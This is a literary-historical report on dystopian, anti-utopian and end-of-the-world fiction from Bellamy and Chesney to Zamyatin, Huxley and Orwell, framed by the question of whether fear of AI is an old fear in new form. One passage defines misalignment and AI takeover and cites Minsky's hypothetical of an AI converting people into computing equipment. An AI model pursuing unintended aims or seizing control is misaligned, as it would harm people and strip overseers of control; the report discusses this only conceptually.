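# Dystopian and end-of-the-world fiction since the 1880s, and whether fear of AI is its latest form

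## The stories, the terms and the question

Dystopian fiction describes societies worse than the author's own. End-of-the-world fiction describes the destruction of humanity or its civilization. Both have older roots, but they became common in the last decades of the nineteenth century, and writers have produced them steadily since. Writers' fears changed several times. Around 1890 they often feared socialism or the selective breeding of human beings. Later authors feared war with new scientific weapons, then the atomic bomb, then overpopulation, pollution and a changing climate, then technologies that might run out of control. Thinking machines appear throughout the period, and in the 2020s a number of AI researchers and company heads have warned in earnest that AI could cause human extinction. A common reply is that people have always expected the end of the world and that fear of AI is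 just the current version. That reply combines several claims, and distinguishing them requires a few terms.

### Four kinds of story

In this report, a utopia is a detailed picture of an imagined society that the author considers better than his or her own. One example is William Morris's *News from Nowhere* (1890), which depicts a socialist England of craftsmen and clean rivers. A dystopia is a similarly detailed picture of a society that the author means to be worse, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). John Stuart Mill used a form of the word "dystopia" in Parliament in 1868, but it became common only in the twentieth century.

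An anti-utopia has a narrower target. It is written to show that a particular utopian plan would turn out badly. In *Red England: A Tale of the Socialist Horror* (1909), three doctors must approve every marriage after the revolution, and the state takes children from their parents and raises them. Many people use "dystopia" and "anti-utopia" interchangeably, but a writer can show a terrible society without refuting anyone's plan for a good one. The historian Gregory Claeys (2010) notes in *The origins of dystopia* that Orwell did not intend *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as an anti-utopia.

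End-of-the-world fiction covers stories in which humanity or civilization perishes or nearly does, including stories of the aftermath. An early example is M. P. Shiel's *The Purple Cloud* (1901), in which a cloud of poisonous gas depopulates the earth. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *End of the World* entry finds no firm line between true apocalypse and large-scale disaster. Some books also belong to two kinds at once, such as R. H. Benson's *Lord of the World* (1907), which attacks a secular, socialist future for most of its length and then ends with the Last Day.

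These definitions determine which stories a historian counts. Claeys restricts dystopia to "feasible" visions of social and political development, meaning those not dominated by extraordinary or utterly unrealistic elements. This excludes H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), because Martians do not extend any existing trend, but includes his *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), about a scientist who remakes animals into near-humans. Claeys also excludes conquest by aliens or robots, and God's Judgment Day. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Dystopias* entry defines the term much more broadly, as images of "worlds worse than our own", so it can include Miles J. Breuer's "Paradise and Iron" (1930), in which a mechanical brain built to run a utopia becomes a tyrant. Two scholars reading the same books could therefore give quite different accounts of when writers began to fear machines,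 even if each applied their own definition correctly.

Claeys admits that his boundary moves. He writes that it would have shifted if there had been evidence of life on other planets in 1898, and that a voyage to another planet was science fiction in 1850 but probably would not be in 2020. By the same reasoning, whether a robot takeover counts as a dystopia depends on whether one is possible, which is what people dispute about AI. The wide definition is safer for comparing old fears with the fear of AI, because it includes stories about robots without first settling that dispute. Its drawback is that people now stretch "dystopia" to mean little more than science fiction, or anything dictatorial.

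### Apocalypse and extinction

"Apocalypse" comes from the Greek word for an unveiling. In the religious stories that bear the name, the end of the world reveals the purpose of history: God judges the living and the dead, evil loses, and the saved go on to something better. Extinction reveals no such purpose and leaves nobody for whom the ending could mean anything. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, an article adapted from his book *X-Risk*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan (2020) observes that no ancient mythology contains a physical universe that carries on after the last human dies, or a world's end without a moral lesson. In an essay for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, he writes that apocalypse secures "a sense of an ending", whereas extinction forecasts "the ending of sense".

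Moynihan argues that people could not fully grasp this idea while they believed that nature sooner or later realizes every possibility, a belief the philosopher Arthur Lovejoy named the principle of plenitude. If the principle holds, whatever dies out will return. The astronomer Edmond Halley suggested that the shock of a comet could destroy every living thing, and thought this had happened several times before, but he assumed that life and civilization had come back each time. The geologist Charles Lyell wrote in his *Principles of Geology* that the iguanodon might reappear in the woods. A few years later, the theologian Edward Nares drew the comforting conclusion: "Here then is no extinction for us." By the late 1850s Lyell had given up this comforting view and admitted in his private notebooks that the law of extinction must be the same for people as for animals.

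Historians disagree about the date of the change, but both accounts below make the idea of human extinction far newer than that of Judgment Day. In the Futures Podcast interview *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, Moynihan dates the first worries about extinction by natural disaster to about 1750 and the first sustained worries about self-inflicted extinction to about 1900, and says the latter grew stronger after the First World War. An essay in Salon (2023) dates the start to the mid-nineteenth century and describes four sudden breaks in thinking about extinction, three of them within the past eighty years.

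Critics use "secular apocalypse" to mean an imagined end of the world caused by nature or people, with no divine plan or promised redemption. The phrase is slightly contradictory, because "apocalypse" originally meant a revelation, and the secular version has no God to reveal anything.

### The last man

Two early novels, both titled "The Last Man", show the change from one idea to the other. *Le Dernier Homme* (1805) is by Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville, a French priest who preached in praise of the Revolution in 1792 and drowned himself in February 1805. It is set in a far future when the soil no longer bears crops and everyone is sterile except one man and one woman, Omegarus and Syderia. The Spirit of the Earth, who wants to survive, brings them together, but God wants humanity to end. Omegarus has a vision of the cannibals who would descend from him, so he obeys God and leaves Syderia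 to die, and the world ends.

Readers have never agreed on how religious Grainville's novel is. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cousin de Grainville, Jean-Baptiste* entry calls the plot a confused mixture of the Christian end of the world and Enlightenment hopes of material progress. Audrey Borowski, a historian of ideas, stresses that Grainville leaves out the resurrection of the dead and the final judgment, which a Christian would expect at this point. The literary scholar Laura Todeschini (2025), in *The World Was All Before Them*, still places the book within a theological frame. She seems right. The earth wears out from natural causes, but God wills the end and a man's obedience brings it on, so the novel is at most halfway to a secular apocalypse.

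In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a plague of unknown origin near the end of the twenty-first century kills everyone except the narrator, Lionel Verney, who wanders through the empty cities of Europe. Nobody sends the plague or learns anything from it. Todeschini quotes the critic Kari Lokke, who contrasts the book with most nineteenth-century versions, in which cosmic or divine forces destroy the earth along with its people. Shelley's humanity dies amid a blooming nature "utterly indifferent to its fate". Moynihan therefore considers the novel the first proper picture of an existential catastrophe in which other life goes on. Verney's wandering also breaks the biblical pattern. Lorenzo DiTommaso, whom *A World Without Us* cites, calls "postapocalyptic" strictly an oxymoron, because in the Bible the story stops once salvation has come. Reviewers hated the book. Time's *The Last Man*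 (2010) quotes the words "sickening" and "diseased imagination", and no new edition appeared until 1965.

Lord Byron's poem "Darkness", which preceded Shelley's novel, describes the last people on a sunless earth. He wrote it in 1816, known as the year without a summer because dust from the 1815 eruption of the Indonesian volcano Tambora had cooled the world. Lisa Vox, in *Secular vs. Scientific Apocalypticism*, reports that the historian Warren Wagar dates the secular apocalypse to these two works. Vox calls both of them philosophical and sees a separate, scientific kind of apocalypse emerging only after Darwin published *The Origin of Species* in 1859, as writers drew on evolution and new technology for their endings. The scientific kind multiplied from the 1880s onward.

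Critics have explained Shelley's novel in at least three ways. The first is that she was in mourning. The Keats-Shelley Blog's *Mary Shelley’s The Last Man* (2026) quotes her journal for May 1824, in which she feels like "the last relic of a beloved race", and readers have long recognized her dead husband and Byron among the characters. Todeschini adds disappointment after the French Revolution and the shock of the eruption of Tambora, which brought famine and disease to large parts of the world. A fear, like a novel, can come from private grief, a political mood and a real physical danger all at once.

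### What "just the current version" can mean

Someone who calls the fear of AI just the current version of an old fear may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Fear of AI may come from stories. Plays, novels and films have shown machines turning on their makers for over a century, and on this view audiences now see real AI systems through those plots. In its weak form, the claim is only that fiction supplied the images and vocabulary; in its strong form, it is that there would be little fear without the fiction. Defenders of either version have to trace a path from particular stories to particular people's beliefs, since a warning can resemble a film without coming from it. The Economist's *The Age of Pseudocognition* (2023), an essay written for an issue on how to worry about AI, instead traces the modern fear of man-made extinction to nuclear weapons,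 a threat that "rubbed off on other technologies".

A different argument is that earlier warnings of catastrophe failed, so the warning about AI will probably fail too. In statistical terms, it relies on a reference class, which is the set of past cases used to estimate the chances of a new one, and a base rate, which is how often the event happened within that set. If none of a hundred warnings of doom came true, the base rate is zero in a hundred, and the next warning looks unlikely to come true. Whoever argues this way must decide whether the class includes novels or only forecasts by people with relevant knowledge, and whether it includes threats to one country or only threats to the species. They must also decide what counts as failure. Writers of dystopias usually want their readers to change course, and if readers do, the predicted disaster doesn't happen, just as it wouldn't have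 if the writer had been wrong.

The third claim is that such fears reflect the social stress of their time, and that the stated danger partly stands in for something else. Vox's example is Pierton W. Dooner's *The Last Days of the Republic* (1880), in which Chinese immigrants overrun and destroy the United States. Dooner, an Arizona newspaper editor, presented a racial fear as a forecast. Vox connects stories of this kind with anxiety over immigration, industry and new machines. The encyclopedia entry *Dystopias* makes a similar point about the 1960s, when writers took up overpopulation and pollution "to justify rather than to cause the pessimistic outlook" of the decade. The literary scholar Tyler Austin Harper uses "extinction panic" to mean a short period of intense belief that humanity will soon destroy itself. Such fears can also involve class. Los Angeles Review of Books' *Elites Against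 Extinction*, subtitled "The Dark History of a Cultural Paranoia", complains that the word "eugenics" never occurs in the 424 pages of Moynihan's *X-Risk*. The complaint implies that worry about the survival of the species has often been worry about which people would make it up. Applied to AI, the claim would be that people who say they fear extinction are really troubled by something nearer, such as their jobs or the power of a few companies.

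Or the fear may have the shape of a religious apocalypse, in which a power greater than any human is about to arrive, it will bring either paradise or destruction, and a small group can read the signs. Scholars have long interpreted secular beliefs this way, and Ben Jones reviews their debate in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, a chapter of his book *Apocalypse without God*. Eric Voegelin argued in 1938 that Nazism and communism carried on medieval visions of a perfect empire. Karl Löwith extended the argument to the ordinary modern belief in progress, and in 1957 Norman Cohn compared modern revolutionaries with medieval sects. Two critics answered them in the 1960s. Judith Shklar replied that communism never promised eternal salvation, without which, in her view, the comparison fails. Hans Blumenberg distinguished an event that breaks into history from outside, as God's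 judgment does, from a future that people extrapolate from the present. He added that people often use the label "apocalyptic" to make an opponent look irrational. Jones proposes using the term "secular apocalyptic thought" more strictly, only where the secular thinker openly refers to the religious kind. Moynihan agrees with the critics, at least according to his publisher, Penguin Random House, whose description of *X-Risk* presents the idea of existential risk as "far from being a secular reprise" of religious prophecy.

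The claim that AI is a distinct kind of threat opposes all four. A bomb or a factory does only what people set it to do, but an AI system may choose its own means to an end, and the more capable it is, the less its developers can foresee those means. Three terms recur in this argument. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. An AI takeover is when AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. An existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The reasoning predates these terms. According to Moynihan's timeline, the mathematician I. J. Good speculated in 1965 that an AI able to improve itself could set off an "intelligence explosion" and far surpass people. In 2000 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky suggested that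 an AI given the task of solving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, might turn all the matter in the solar system, including people, into computing equipment.

People who hold this view can accept that films shaped the public's picture of AI and that some of those who worry about it sound like preachers. Those points explain why people believe in the danger, but a belief with a disreputable origin can still be true. Only the argument from failed warnings bears directly on how likely the disaster is, and defenders of the view reply that the earlier cases are the wrong ones to count. That reply does not establish how likely the disaster is, because AI could be unlike every earlier danger and still never do the harm they fear.

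## Utopian novels and the turn to dystopia, 1888 to 1924

In the 1880s novelists began to write in large numbers about two plans for remaking society, socialism and selective breeding. Some presented these plans as hopes and others as dangers. Dystopias were already common by 1900, and writers never stopped producing utopias, so the First World War cannot be the whole explanation for the shift from hopeful books to fearful ones. In the common account, as Claeys summarizes it, the war's slaughter destroyed a Victorian faith in reason and science, and afterwards writers mostly imagined bad societies.

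### Bellamy's plan and its followers

Edward Bellamy, a little-known novelist from Massachusetts, started the wave of utopian novels with *Looking Backward: 2000–1887* (1888). Its narrator, Julian West, falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in the year 2000 in the house of a Dr. Leete, who explains the new society to him. Decker, in *Edward Bellamy, Looking Backward 2000–1887 (1888)*, describes how that society came about. Large companies squeezed out small ones and then merged into trusts, which fixed prices. The nation absorbed all the trusts into a single "Great Trust" instead of breaking them up, and became the only producer and employer. Nobody had to fight for this, because it was the final step in the merging of companies.

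Every citizen then serves in an industrial army from twenty-one to forty-five, spending three years as a common laborer before choosing a skilled occupation. Everyone receives an equal share of the nation's output as credit, since money and private trade no longer exist. Rank and public honor replace wages as the reason to work hard. Bellamy also expected the people themselves to improve. No woman in his Boston needs a husband's income, so women choose the best men, and Dr. Leete credits this with the "race perfection" of the year 2000. Roemer, in *Sex Roles, Utopia and Change*, quotes Leete's boast that every generation "is sifted through a little finer mesh from the last."

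Bellamy insisted in a postscript to *Looking Backward* that he meant the book "in all seriousness, as a forecast" and that the new era was near. Many readers took him at his word. By 1891 the book had sold half a million copies, according to Jacobin's *Bellamy and Morris's Dueling Utopias* (2025), and among American books of the century only *Uncle Tom's Cabin* outsold it. Admirers founded Nationalist Clubs, named after Bellamy's term for his system, to promote the plan. Jacobin counts more than 162 of them, and Roemer counts 500. In April 1890 an article titled *Looking Backward* in the Wairarapa Daily, a small New Zealand newspaper, reported with some scorn that many labor organizations were using this "purely visionary" novel as a textbook.

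The number of utopian works that followed depends on what a scholar counts. Roemer says that hundreds of books published between 1888 and 1900 could vaguely pass as utopian, and he selects 150 that give detailed descriptions of an ideal American civilization or detailed plans for founding one. Pfaelzer (1975), in *Utopian Fiction in America, 1880-1900*, finds over one hundred American works between 1886 and 1896. *Themes in Utopian Fiction in English Before Wells* (Sargent, 1976) is the widest survey. Sargent set out to read every surviving utopia published in English since 1516, and he counts a little over 160 between 1800 and 1887 and about as many again between 1888 and 1895. The rate rose from about two books a year to about twenty. His totals include dystopias and satires, so the increase shows a new interest in imaginary societies but not necessarily a more hopeful mood.

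Pfaelzer thinks the wave of utopian novels was a product of social stress. In her account, middle-class authors were reacting to the demands of workers, farmers and women, at a time when the Knights of Labor, a national union, grew from 28,000 members in 1880 to 700,000 in 1886. Roemer describes a typical author who fits this account, a white, Protestant professional of about fifty who wanted reform but feared that it might undermine his own class. Sargent is more skeptical. He calls the belief that utopias cluster around economic depressions "wildly exaggerated", because writers produced them constantly. The dates suggest that both are partly right. Pfaelzer herself describes the 1870s through the 1890s as one long depression, yet the surge in utopian novels came only after 1888. Hard times gave authors a subject and an audience, but they also needed a bestseller as a model.

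### The replies to Bellamy

Morris, a fellow socialist, was one of Bellamy's sharpest critics. In a June 1889 review, also titled *Looking Backward*, he praised the attack on monopoly but complained that "a machine-life" was the best Bellamy could imagine. The citizens of the new Boston reminded him of "a huge standing army, tightly drilled", forced to turn out goods for every caprice. Bellamy wanted to shorten the working day by adding machinery. Morris answered that new machines would create new wants, so people would spend as much energy as before, and that it was better to make work a pleasure. He also wanted units of government small enough for every citizen to feel responsible for the details.

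Morris also warned that some readers of utopias would take the speculations as facts, and would either waste their efforts on them or turn against socialism. He wrote that the only safe way to read a utopia was as "the expression of the temperament of its author", advice that applies equally well to dystopias.

Morris's own utopia, *News from Nowhere*, ran in the socialist newspaper *Commonweal* from January to October 1890, according to Culture Matters. The memoir *William Morris and the Early Days of the Socialist Movement* calls it a "counterblast" to Bellamy. A socialist from Morris's day wakes in a future England that has given up money, prisons and large factories, and uses the Houses of Parliament to store manure. This England won its freedom in a civil war, whereas Bellamy's Boston reached equality through corporate mergers. Bellamy reviewed the book in his own newspaper in 1891.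 He wished Morris had been more definite about economics, and objected to Morris's picture of a future America so backward that it deserved pity.

Opponents of socialism preferred to write sequels in which Bellamy's plan failed. In Conrad Wilbrandt's *Mr East's Experiences in Mr Bellamy's World* (1891), which the Victorian Web's *Homesick in Utopia* summarizes, a German reader of Bellamy falls asleep and wakes in the promised future. He is delighted until he discovers that people still compete for advantage as fiercely as ever. An engineer leaves to make his career in Japan, a war in Central Asia disrupts world trade, and the socialist economy collapses. The story breaks off as food runs low. Richard Michaelis, a Chicago editor whom Roemer quotes, put his hopes in good mothers rather than a new economic system. J. W. Roberts, in his anti-utopia *Looking Within* (1893), compared the heads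 of labor unions to the czar.

Ignatius Donnelly, an American populist politician, wrote a different reply, *Caesar's Column* (1890). The novel is set in the New York of 1988, where magnetic lights and fine hotels dazzle a visitor from a farm in Uganda. He learns that a few capitalists rule a sullen mass of workers who all look alike, and he escapes just before the city falls into chaos. Unlike Wilbrandt, who feared the consequences of Bellamy's revolution, Donnelly feared what would happen if inequality kept growing.

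Sargent finds little new in the themes of the utopias of 1888 to 1895 except the number of anti-utopian novels, almost all of which attacked Bellamy. Dystopias multiplied in the 1890s because his utopia had become popular enough to be worth attacking. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction offers a general explanation: whenever a utopia contains a political program, the program's opponents will try to show that its results would be horrible.

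### Dystopias before 1914

Some of the attacks on socialism are older than Bellamy's book. Claeys lists Charles Fairchild's *The Socialist Revolution of 1888* (1884) and *A Radical Nightmare* (1885), in which revolution brings national collapse and poverty. Anna Bowman Dodd's *The Republic of the Future* (1887) mocks a monotonous socialist New York in the year 2050.

The funniest of these satires, *The New Utopia* by the English humorist Jerome K. Jerome, came a little later, in 1891. The narrator dines on pheasant and truffles with friends at the National Socialist Club, where they toast equality and order more cigars. He goes to bed and wakes a thousand years later. An old man shows him round a city in which each measure to make people equal has exposed some further inequality. The state abolished names because the Montmorencys looked down on the Smiths, and it took over washing because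 the clean looked down on the dirty. Surgeons remove an arm or a leg from unusually strong men and soften the brains of unusually clever ones. The state also abolished marriage, because husbands and wives thought more of their families than of the state. Whenever the narrator asks why these rules are right, his guide answers that the Majority decided them.

Jerome's joke depends on the idea that a planner who wants equality must want it in everything and will never be able to stop. The philosopher Karl Popper and others later made a similar argument seriously, claiming that the wish for a greatly improved society inherently leads to a police state. Claeys gives two objections. First, most utopias require considerably better behavior, not perfection, so their founders need not punish every shortfall. Second, many real attempts at an ideal life, such as monasteries and planned communities,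 never became totalitarian. Both objections also apply to Jerome's idea. Bellamy did not propose to regulate hair color, and although he proposed equal incomes, he kept ranks and medals.

Writers on the left also produced dystopias in these years. H. G. Wells's *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899) is set two hundred years in the future, in a giant city where most people are virtual slaves of the rich and "news-tellers" deceive them. Claeys notes that Wells names Bellamy and Morris in the text to make clear that this is "no Utopia, no Socialistic state". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction treats Wells's early dystopias as forecasts of the world that would follow if socialism did not win. Jack London makes the same argument more violently in *The Iron Heel* (1907), where a league of American business owners crushes the labor movement and holds power for centuries.

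E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) has no ruling class. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food and air and lets them talk to one another through screens. They gradually forget how to repair it, begin to worship it, and die when it breaks down. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls this perhaps the first dystopia caused by advanced technology, but finds the argument halfhearted, because Forster puts more effort into the breakdown than into the horrors of life while the Machine works. That criticism seems a little harsh, since even before the breakdown the main character cannot bear to be touched or to look at the sun. The Machine has no aims of its own, and the harm comes from people's dependence on it.

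These works, all published before the war, cover most of what readers now associate with the genre, including regimentation, mass deception, rule by a small elite and helplessness without machines.

### Claeys's two turns

Claeys proposes a different history, with two turns toward dystopia. He places the first in the 1790s, when the French Revolution had made it seem possible to remake society. Followers of the English philosopher William Godwin, who thought people could learn to live by reason alone, wrote utopias such as Thomas Northmore's *Memoirs of Planetes* (1795). Opponents answered with satires such as Hannah More's *The History of Mr Fantom* (1797), in which the new philosophy leads to disaster. Thomas Malthus attacked the same hopes in his *Essay on Population* (1798), arguing that population would always outrun food.

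The second turn began in the 1880s, and its two subjects were socialism and eugenics. Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Many authors of the time put it in their utopias, though a modern reader would expect it only in dystopias. In *Pyrna* (1875), a community of perfect equality under a Swiss glacier allows no unhealthy child to live. In *Posterity* (1897), the "morally unsound" may not have children. In Andrew Acworth's *A New Eden* (1896), families may have no more than two children, and euthanasia is normal. William Hay's *Three Hundred Years Hence* (1881) presents a happy future in which black people have entirely disappeared, which Claeys notes would be a dystopia for anyone who wasn't white. Writers disagreed about whether the same policy was utopian or dystopian, and readers' views depended partly on whom it would be used against.

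For this reason Claeys denies that the growing number of dystopias shows a decline of the utopian genre. Books in favor of socialism and eugenics kept appearing alongside books against them. Sargent's survey supports him, since at least one positive utopia came out in English in every year of the twentieth century up to the mid-1970s. Wells's career is also hard to fit into a story of fading hope. He wrote his bleakest books in the 1890s and then, from 1901, spent decades arguing for a world state. *A Modern Utopia* (Wells, 1905) was his own improved version of the genre.

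However, utopias can keep appearing while the number of dystopias grows much faster. In *Utopia, Dystopia* (2021), an interview with Ophélie Siméon, Claeys accepts that dystopias vastly outnumbered literary utopias in the twentieth century. His claim is therefore safer as a statement about absolute numbers than about the balance between the two. Neither he nor Sargent gives a yearly count of each type, which would show whether the balance tipped in 1914, after the Russian Revolution or later still. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests a late date, describing the years after the Second World War as the time when British and American society stopped expecting a better future and dystopia turned from a warning into an expectation. Claeys dates the general use of the word "dystopia" in English to the 1950s, which is consistent with a late date.

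### Numbered citizens, before and after the revolution

The Russian novelist Yevgeny Zamyatin wrote *We* in about 1920 and 1921, after the First World War and the Bolshevik revolution, and it first appeared in English in 1924. It closely resembles Jerome's story of thirty years earlier, which suggests that these events did not create modern dystopia. Both writers give men odd numbers and women even ones, which Jerome's citizens wear in metal on their collars. Everyone dresses alike, in gray tunics in Jerome and pale blue uniforms in Zamyatin. In both cities the state fixes when people get up and eat, and decides who may have children. Surgeons in both operate on the brain, to remove unusual intelligence in Jerome and imagination in Zamyatin.

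Claeys says that Jerome's story anticipated *We*, but not that Zamyatin copied it. Other writers also used numbers as a sign of lost individuality. In *A Modern Utopia*, Wells complained that the people in utopias resembled the figures in the printed key to a large group portrait, which has a numbered oval in place of each face. Wells was criticizing bad characterization, but Zamyatin, whom he influenced, invented a society in which people have numbers instead of names.

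The differences between the two works reflect what happened in the years between them. Jerome's narrator is a tourist who finds the city dull and would like to see the countryside. Zamyatin's narrator, D-503, is a loyal engineer who keeps a diary in praise of the One State, then falls in love with a rebel and is alarmed to find that he has private feelings. Jerome's city is ruled by the Majority, which nobody resists, while Zamyatin's has a single ruler, the Benefactor, whom the citizens re-elect unanimously, as well as secret police, an underground opposition, torture and executions. The rebel, I-330, argues that there can be no final revolution, just as there is no highest number. Here Zamyatin was arguing against the Bolsheviks, who had won a revolution and thought it was the last. He had joined them as a student and gone to prison for it under the czar, and their government later banned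 his book.

War and revolution thus led writers from joking about proposals to writing novels about life under a government, and also gave them new targets. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists two anti-German dystopias from these years, Owen Gregory's *Meccania* (1918) and Milo Hastings's *City of Endless Night* (1920). But it calls the conflict between capitalism and socialism the greatest single stimulus to dystopian writing, and that conflict dates back at least to the replies to Bellamy.

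### Huxley, Orwell and what the war changed

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) combines the two subjects of Claeys's second turn. A World State breeds its citizens into fixed classes, from intelligent rulers down to contented laborers, and keeps them happy with casual sex and a drug called soma. Huxley's targets included Wells's world state. Claeys argues that Huxley was less concerned with science itself than with how servitude becomes attractive, and that he was attacking American consumerism as much as any dictatorship.

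The rulers in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) control their subjects through fear instead of pleasure. They watch and torture them and continually rewrite the past. Claeys traces this to events well after 1918. Orwell went to Spain at the end of 1936 to fight for the Republic. There he came to believe in socialism and saw Moscow subvert the Republican cause. He concluded that many socialist intellectuals worshipped power. The novel satirizes Stalinism, but Orwell remained a socialist until his death.

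By then, both dangers that novelists had described in the 1880s had partly become real. Indiana passed a compulsory sterilization law in 1907, and Germany passed one in 1933, before the Nazi government turned to mass murder. The Soviet Union had a single party, a secret police and a planned economy, and under Stalin it destroyed the richer peasants as a class. The novelists were much less accurate about where it would happen. Most of the British and American ones expected the dictatorship in London or New York, but it came in Russia and Germany. Bellamy's cheerful forecast was even less accurate. Boston had no Great Trust in 2000, and Decker observes that complaints about the concentration of wealth had, if anything, grown more pressing.

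The First World War clearly changed the plots by making war the origin of the new order. Earlier, Bellamy's new order grows out of business mergers, and Jerome's out of a revolution in 1899. In Zamyatin, the One State follows a Two Hundred Years' War that killed most of humanity. Huxley's World State takes over after a Nine Years' War, when people will accept any control in return for peace, and Orwell's superstates emerge from an atomic war and never stop fighting. Wells had already imagined a world state arising from catastrophe before 1914, but he thought the result would be worth having. After the war, writers readily believed that frightened people would give up their freedom, but doubted that they would get anything good in exchange.

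When Orwell wrote about *We* in 1946, with Stalin still in power in Russia, he thought its main subject was "not any particular country but the implied aims of industrial civilisation". Morris had disliked something very similar about Bellamy's Boston in 1889.

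## Stories of future war and the extinction fears of the 1920s

While Bellamy's admirers and critics argued about the society of the year 2000, other writers described wars they expected much sooner. A future-war story presents a coming war as if it had already happened, usually to argue for a policy such as a larger army. Before 1914, most of these writers feared that their own country would be defeated. After the First World War, politicians, scientists and novelists began to warn that another war could destroy civilization or even the human species.

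### "The Battle of Dorking"

The fashion for stories of future war began with "The Battle of Dorking", a short story that George Chesney, a British army engineer, published anonymously in Blackwood's Magazine in May 1871. Germany had just beaten France with a mass army, and Britain was debating how to reform its own. Clarke (1997), in *Before and After The Battle of Dorking*, quotes the letter in which Chesney proposed the story to his editor. Chesney thought a tale of a successful invasion would bring home "the necessity for a thorough reorganisation".

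The narrator is an old man telling his grandchildren about the German conquest of England fifty years earlier. In his youth he belonged to the half-trained Volunteers. The British fleet is far away when the Germans land. He and his badly equipped comrades march back and forth, unsure what to do, until the defenders make their last stand at Dorking, in Surrey, and lose. The Germans then dismantle Britain and seize its colonies, according to Graf's *Identity and Empire in British Future-War Fiction, 1871-1914*. The old man blames the idle rich, the poor who begrudged the cost of defense, and politicians who would not make men serve. Chesney wanted conscription, and he built the plot to make it look like the only answer. Clarke points out that Chesney had to send the fleet away because otherwise the Germans could not have landed.

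By mid-July Blackwood's had sold more than 80,000 copies. Translations into six languages appeared within months, and opponents published about twenty replies that told the story differently. William Gladstone, the prime minister, spoke out against its "alarmism". The Times commissioned a rival account of the invasion and introduced it by remarking that "one imaginary history is, as far as argument goes, as good as another". The remark was fair, because a story can make a danger vivid, but its author decides who wins, so the ending is not evidence of what would really happen.

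Chesney's story clearly changed fiction, but there is little sign that it changed the military policy he was writing about. The excitement was brief, sales had collapsed by the end of September, and Britain did not introduce conscription until 1916. The American publisher George Haven Putnam claimed in 1915 that the story had brought the Volunteers into existence, which cannot be right, since its narrator is already a Volunteer. Clarke suggests that if Britain had followed Chesney's advice, a much larger army might have prevented the war of 1914, though nobody can test this.

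### Four hundred stories of the next war

In *Future-War Fiction*, Clarke (1997) estimates that at least four hundred future-war stories appeared in English, French or German between 1871 and 1914. He says all the earlier ones would fit in a modest briefcase. About two-thirds of the new stories kept close to the political and military facts of the day, and most of their writers wanted more soldiers or more ships. Some were officers, including Émile Driant, a French infantry officer who wrote more than 7,600 pages about imaginary wars under the name Capitaine Danrit and died at Verdun in 1916.

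The enemy in British invasion stories changed with the news. In 1882, when engineers proposed a tunnel under the English Channel, authors described French troops seizing it. Germany began to build a large navy in 1898, and over the next few years the invaders became German. William Le Queux described a Franco-Russian invasion for one of Alfred Harmsworth's papers in 1894, and a German one for Harmsworth's *Daily Mail* in 1906. The second story, *The Invasion of 1910*, sold over a million copies as a book. Authors were responding to real changes in the balance of power, but editors had also learned that invasion stories sold newspapers.

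Other stories had little to do with any real military threat. In Jack London's "The Unparalleled Invasion" (1910), the white powers decide that China's population is growing too fast. In 1976 they drop glass tubes of disease germs on the country and kill everyone in it, which London treats as a sensible precaution. Driant admitted in the dedication to his novel about an African invasion of Europe that the reverse was happening, since the European powers were dividing Africa among themselves as they liked. Wells deliberately used the same reversal in *The War of the Worlds*, where he compares the Martian attack on England with European settlers' extermination of the Tasmanians. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Battle of Dorking* entry, he also borrowed from Chesney by having his Martians ravage the same countryside near London.

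### The short war they expected

*The Great War of 189-* (1891), which a team of military and naval experts wrote for the magazine *Black and White*, is a good example of what most people expected of a future war. Someone tries to assassinate Prince Ferdinand of Bulgaria. Serbia attacks Bulgaria, Austria-Hungary and Russia send in troops, and their alliances bring in Germany and France. Britain stays out at first and then joins the war against France and Russia. Apart from Britain's choice of side, the plot closely resembles the events of 1914. But the armies use cavalry charges, most battles last a day, few soldiers die, and the war is over by Christmas.

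The actual war lasted more than four years and killed about nine million soldiers. By the end of 1914 trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland, and for most of the next three years neither side could move the western front more than a few miles. Stories of imaginary wars had included many of the weapons used in the real one. Albert Robida, a French illustrator, drew armored vehicles, bombers, flamethrowers and poison gas in the 1880s, mostly as comedy. Arthur Conan Doyle anticipated the German submarine campaign in his story "Danger" (1914). But hardly anyone worked out how such weapons would change a war as a whole. *History Then and Now (1997)*, an essay in Partisan Review, similarly notes that the many pre-war books on the coming conflict did not dwell on its horrors.

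Better evidence was available from the American Civil War and the Franco-German War of 1870, which had shown how well riflemen could hold a position against attackers. Ivan Bloch, a financier from Russian-ruled Poland, spent about nine years studying the wars since 1870, including their casualties, rates of fire and ammunition supplies. In a six-volume work, he concluded that a great war had become impossible, and that any attempt to fight one would be suicide for the existing political order. The French scientist Charles Richet was more optimistic. He argued in 1892 that nations would draw back from war because a great battle could now kill 300,000 men in a few hours. Both men were wrong to think that the expected destruction would prevent a great war. But Bloch described that destruction much more accurately than the novelists did, and the First World War did bring down the Russian, German,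 Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires.

### Wells and the war that nobody wins

In *The War in the Air*, Wells (1908) came closer than the other novelists to imagining a long war. A runaway balloon carries his hero, a former bicycle-shop assistant named Bert Smallways, out of England, and he ends up with the German air fleet. The Germans destroy central New York from the air, but the Americans refuse to submit. The other European powers attack Germany, and then a huge air fleet from China and Japan attacks both Europe and America.

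Most of the damage in the novel comes from economic collapse. Bombing destroys so much property that people lose confidence and hoard gold, credit disappears, and trade and industry stop. Famine reaches the working-class districts of every city within three weeks. Plans for a cheap flying machine then spread around the world, until even robber bands have aircraft. A plague called the Purple Death follows. After five years no organized government survives, and people live much as they did in the ninth century. Humanity survives, but nobody has won and no one is left with the authority to end the war.

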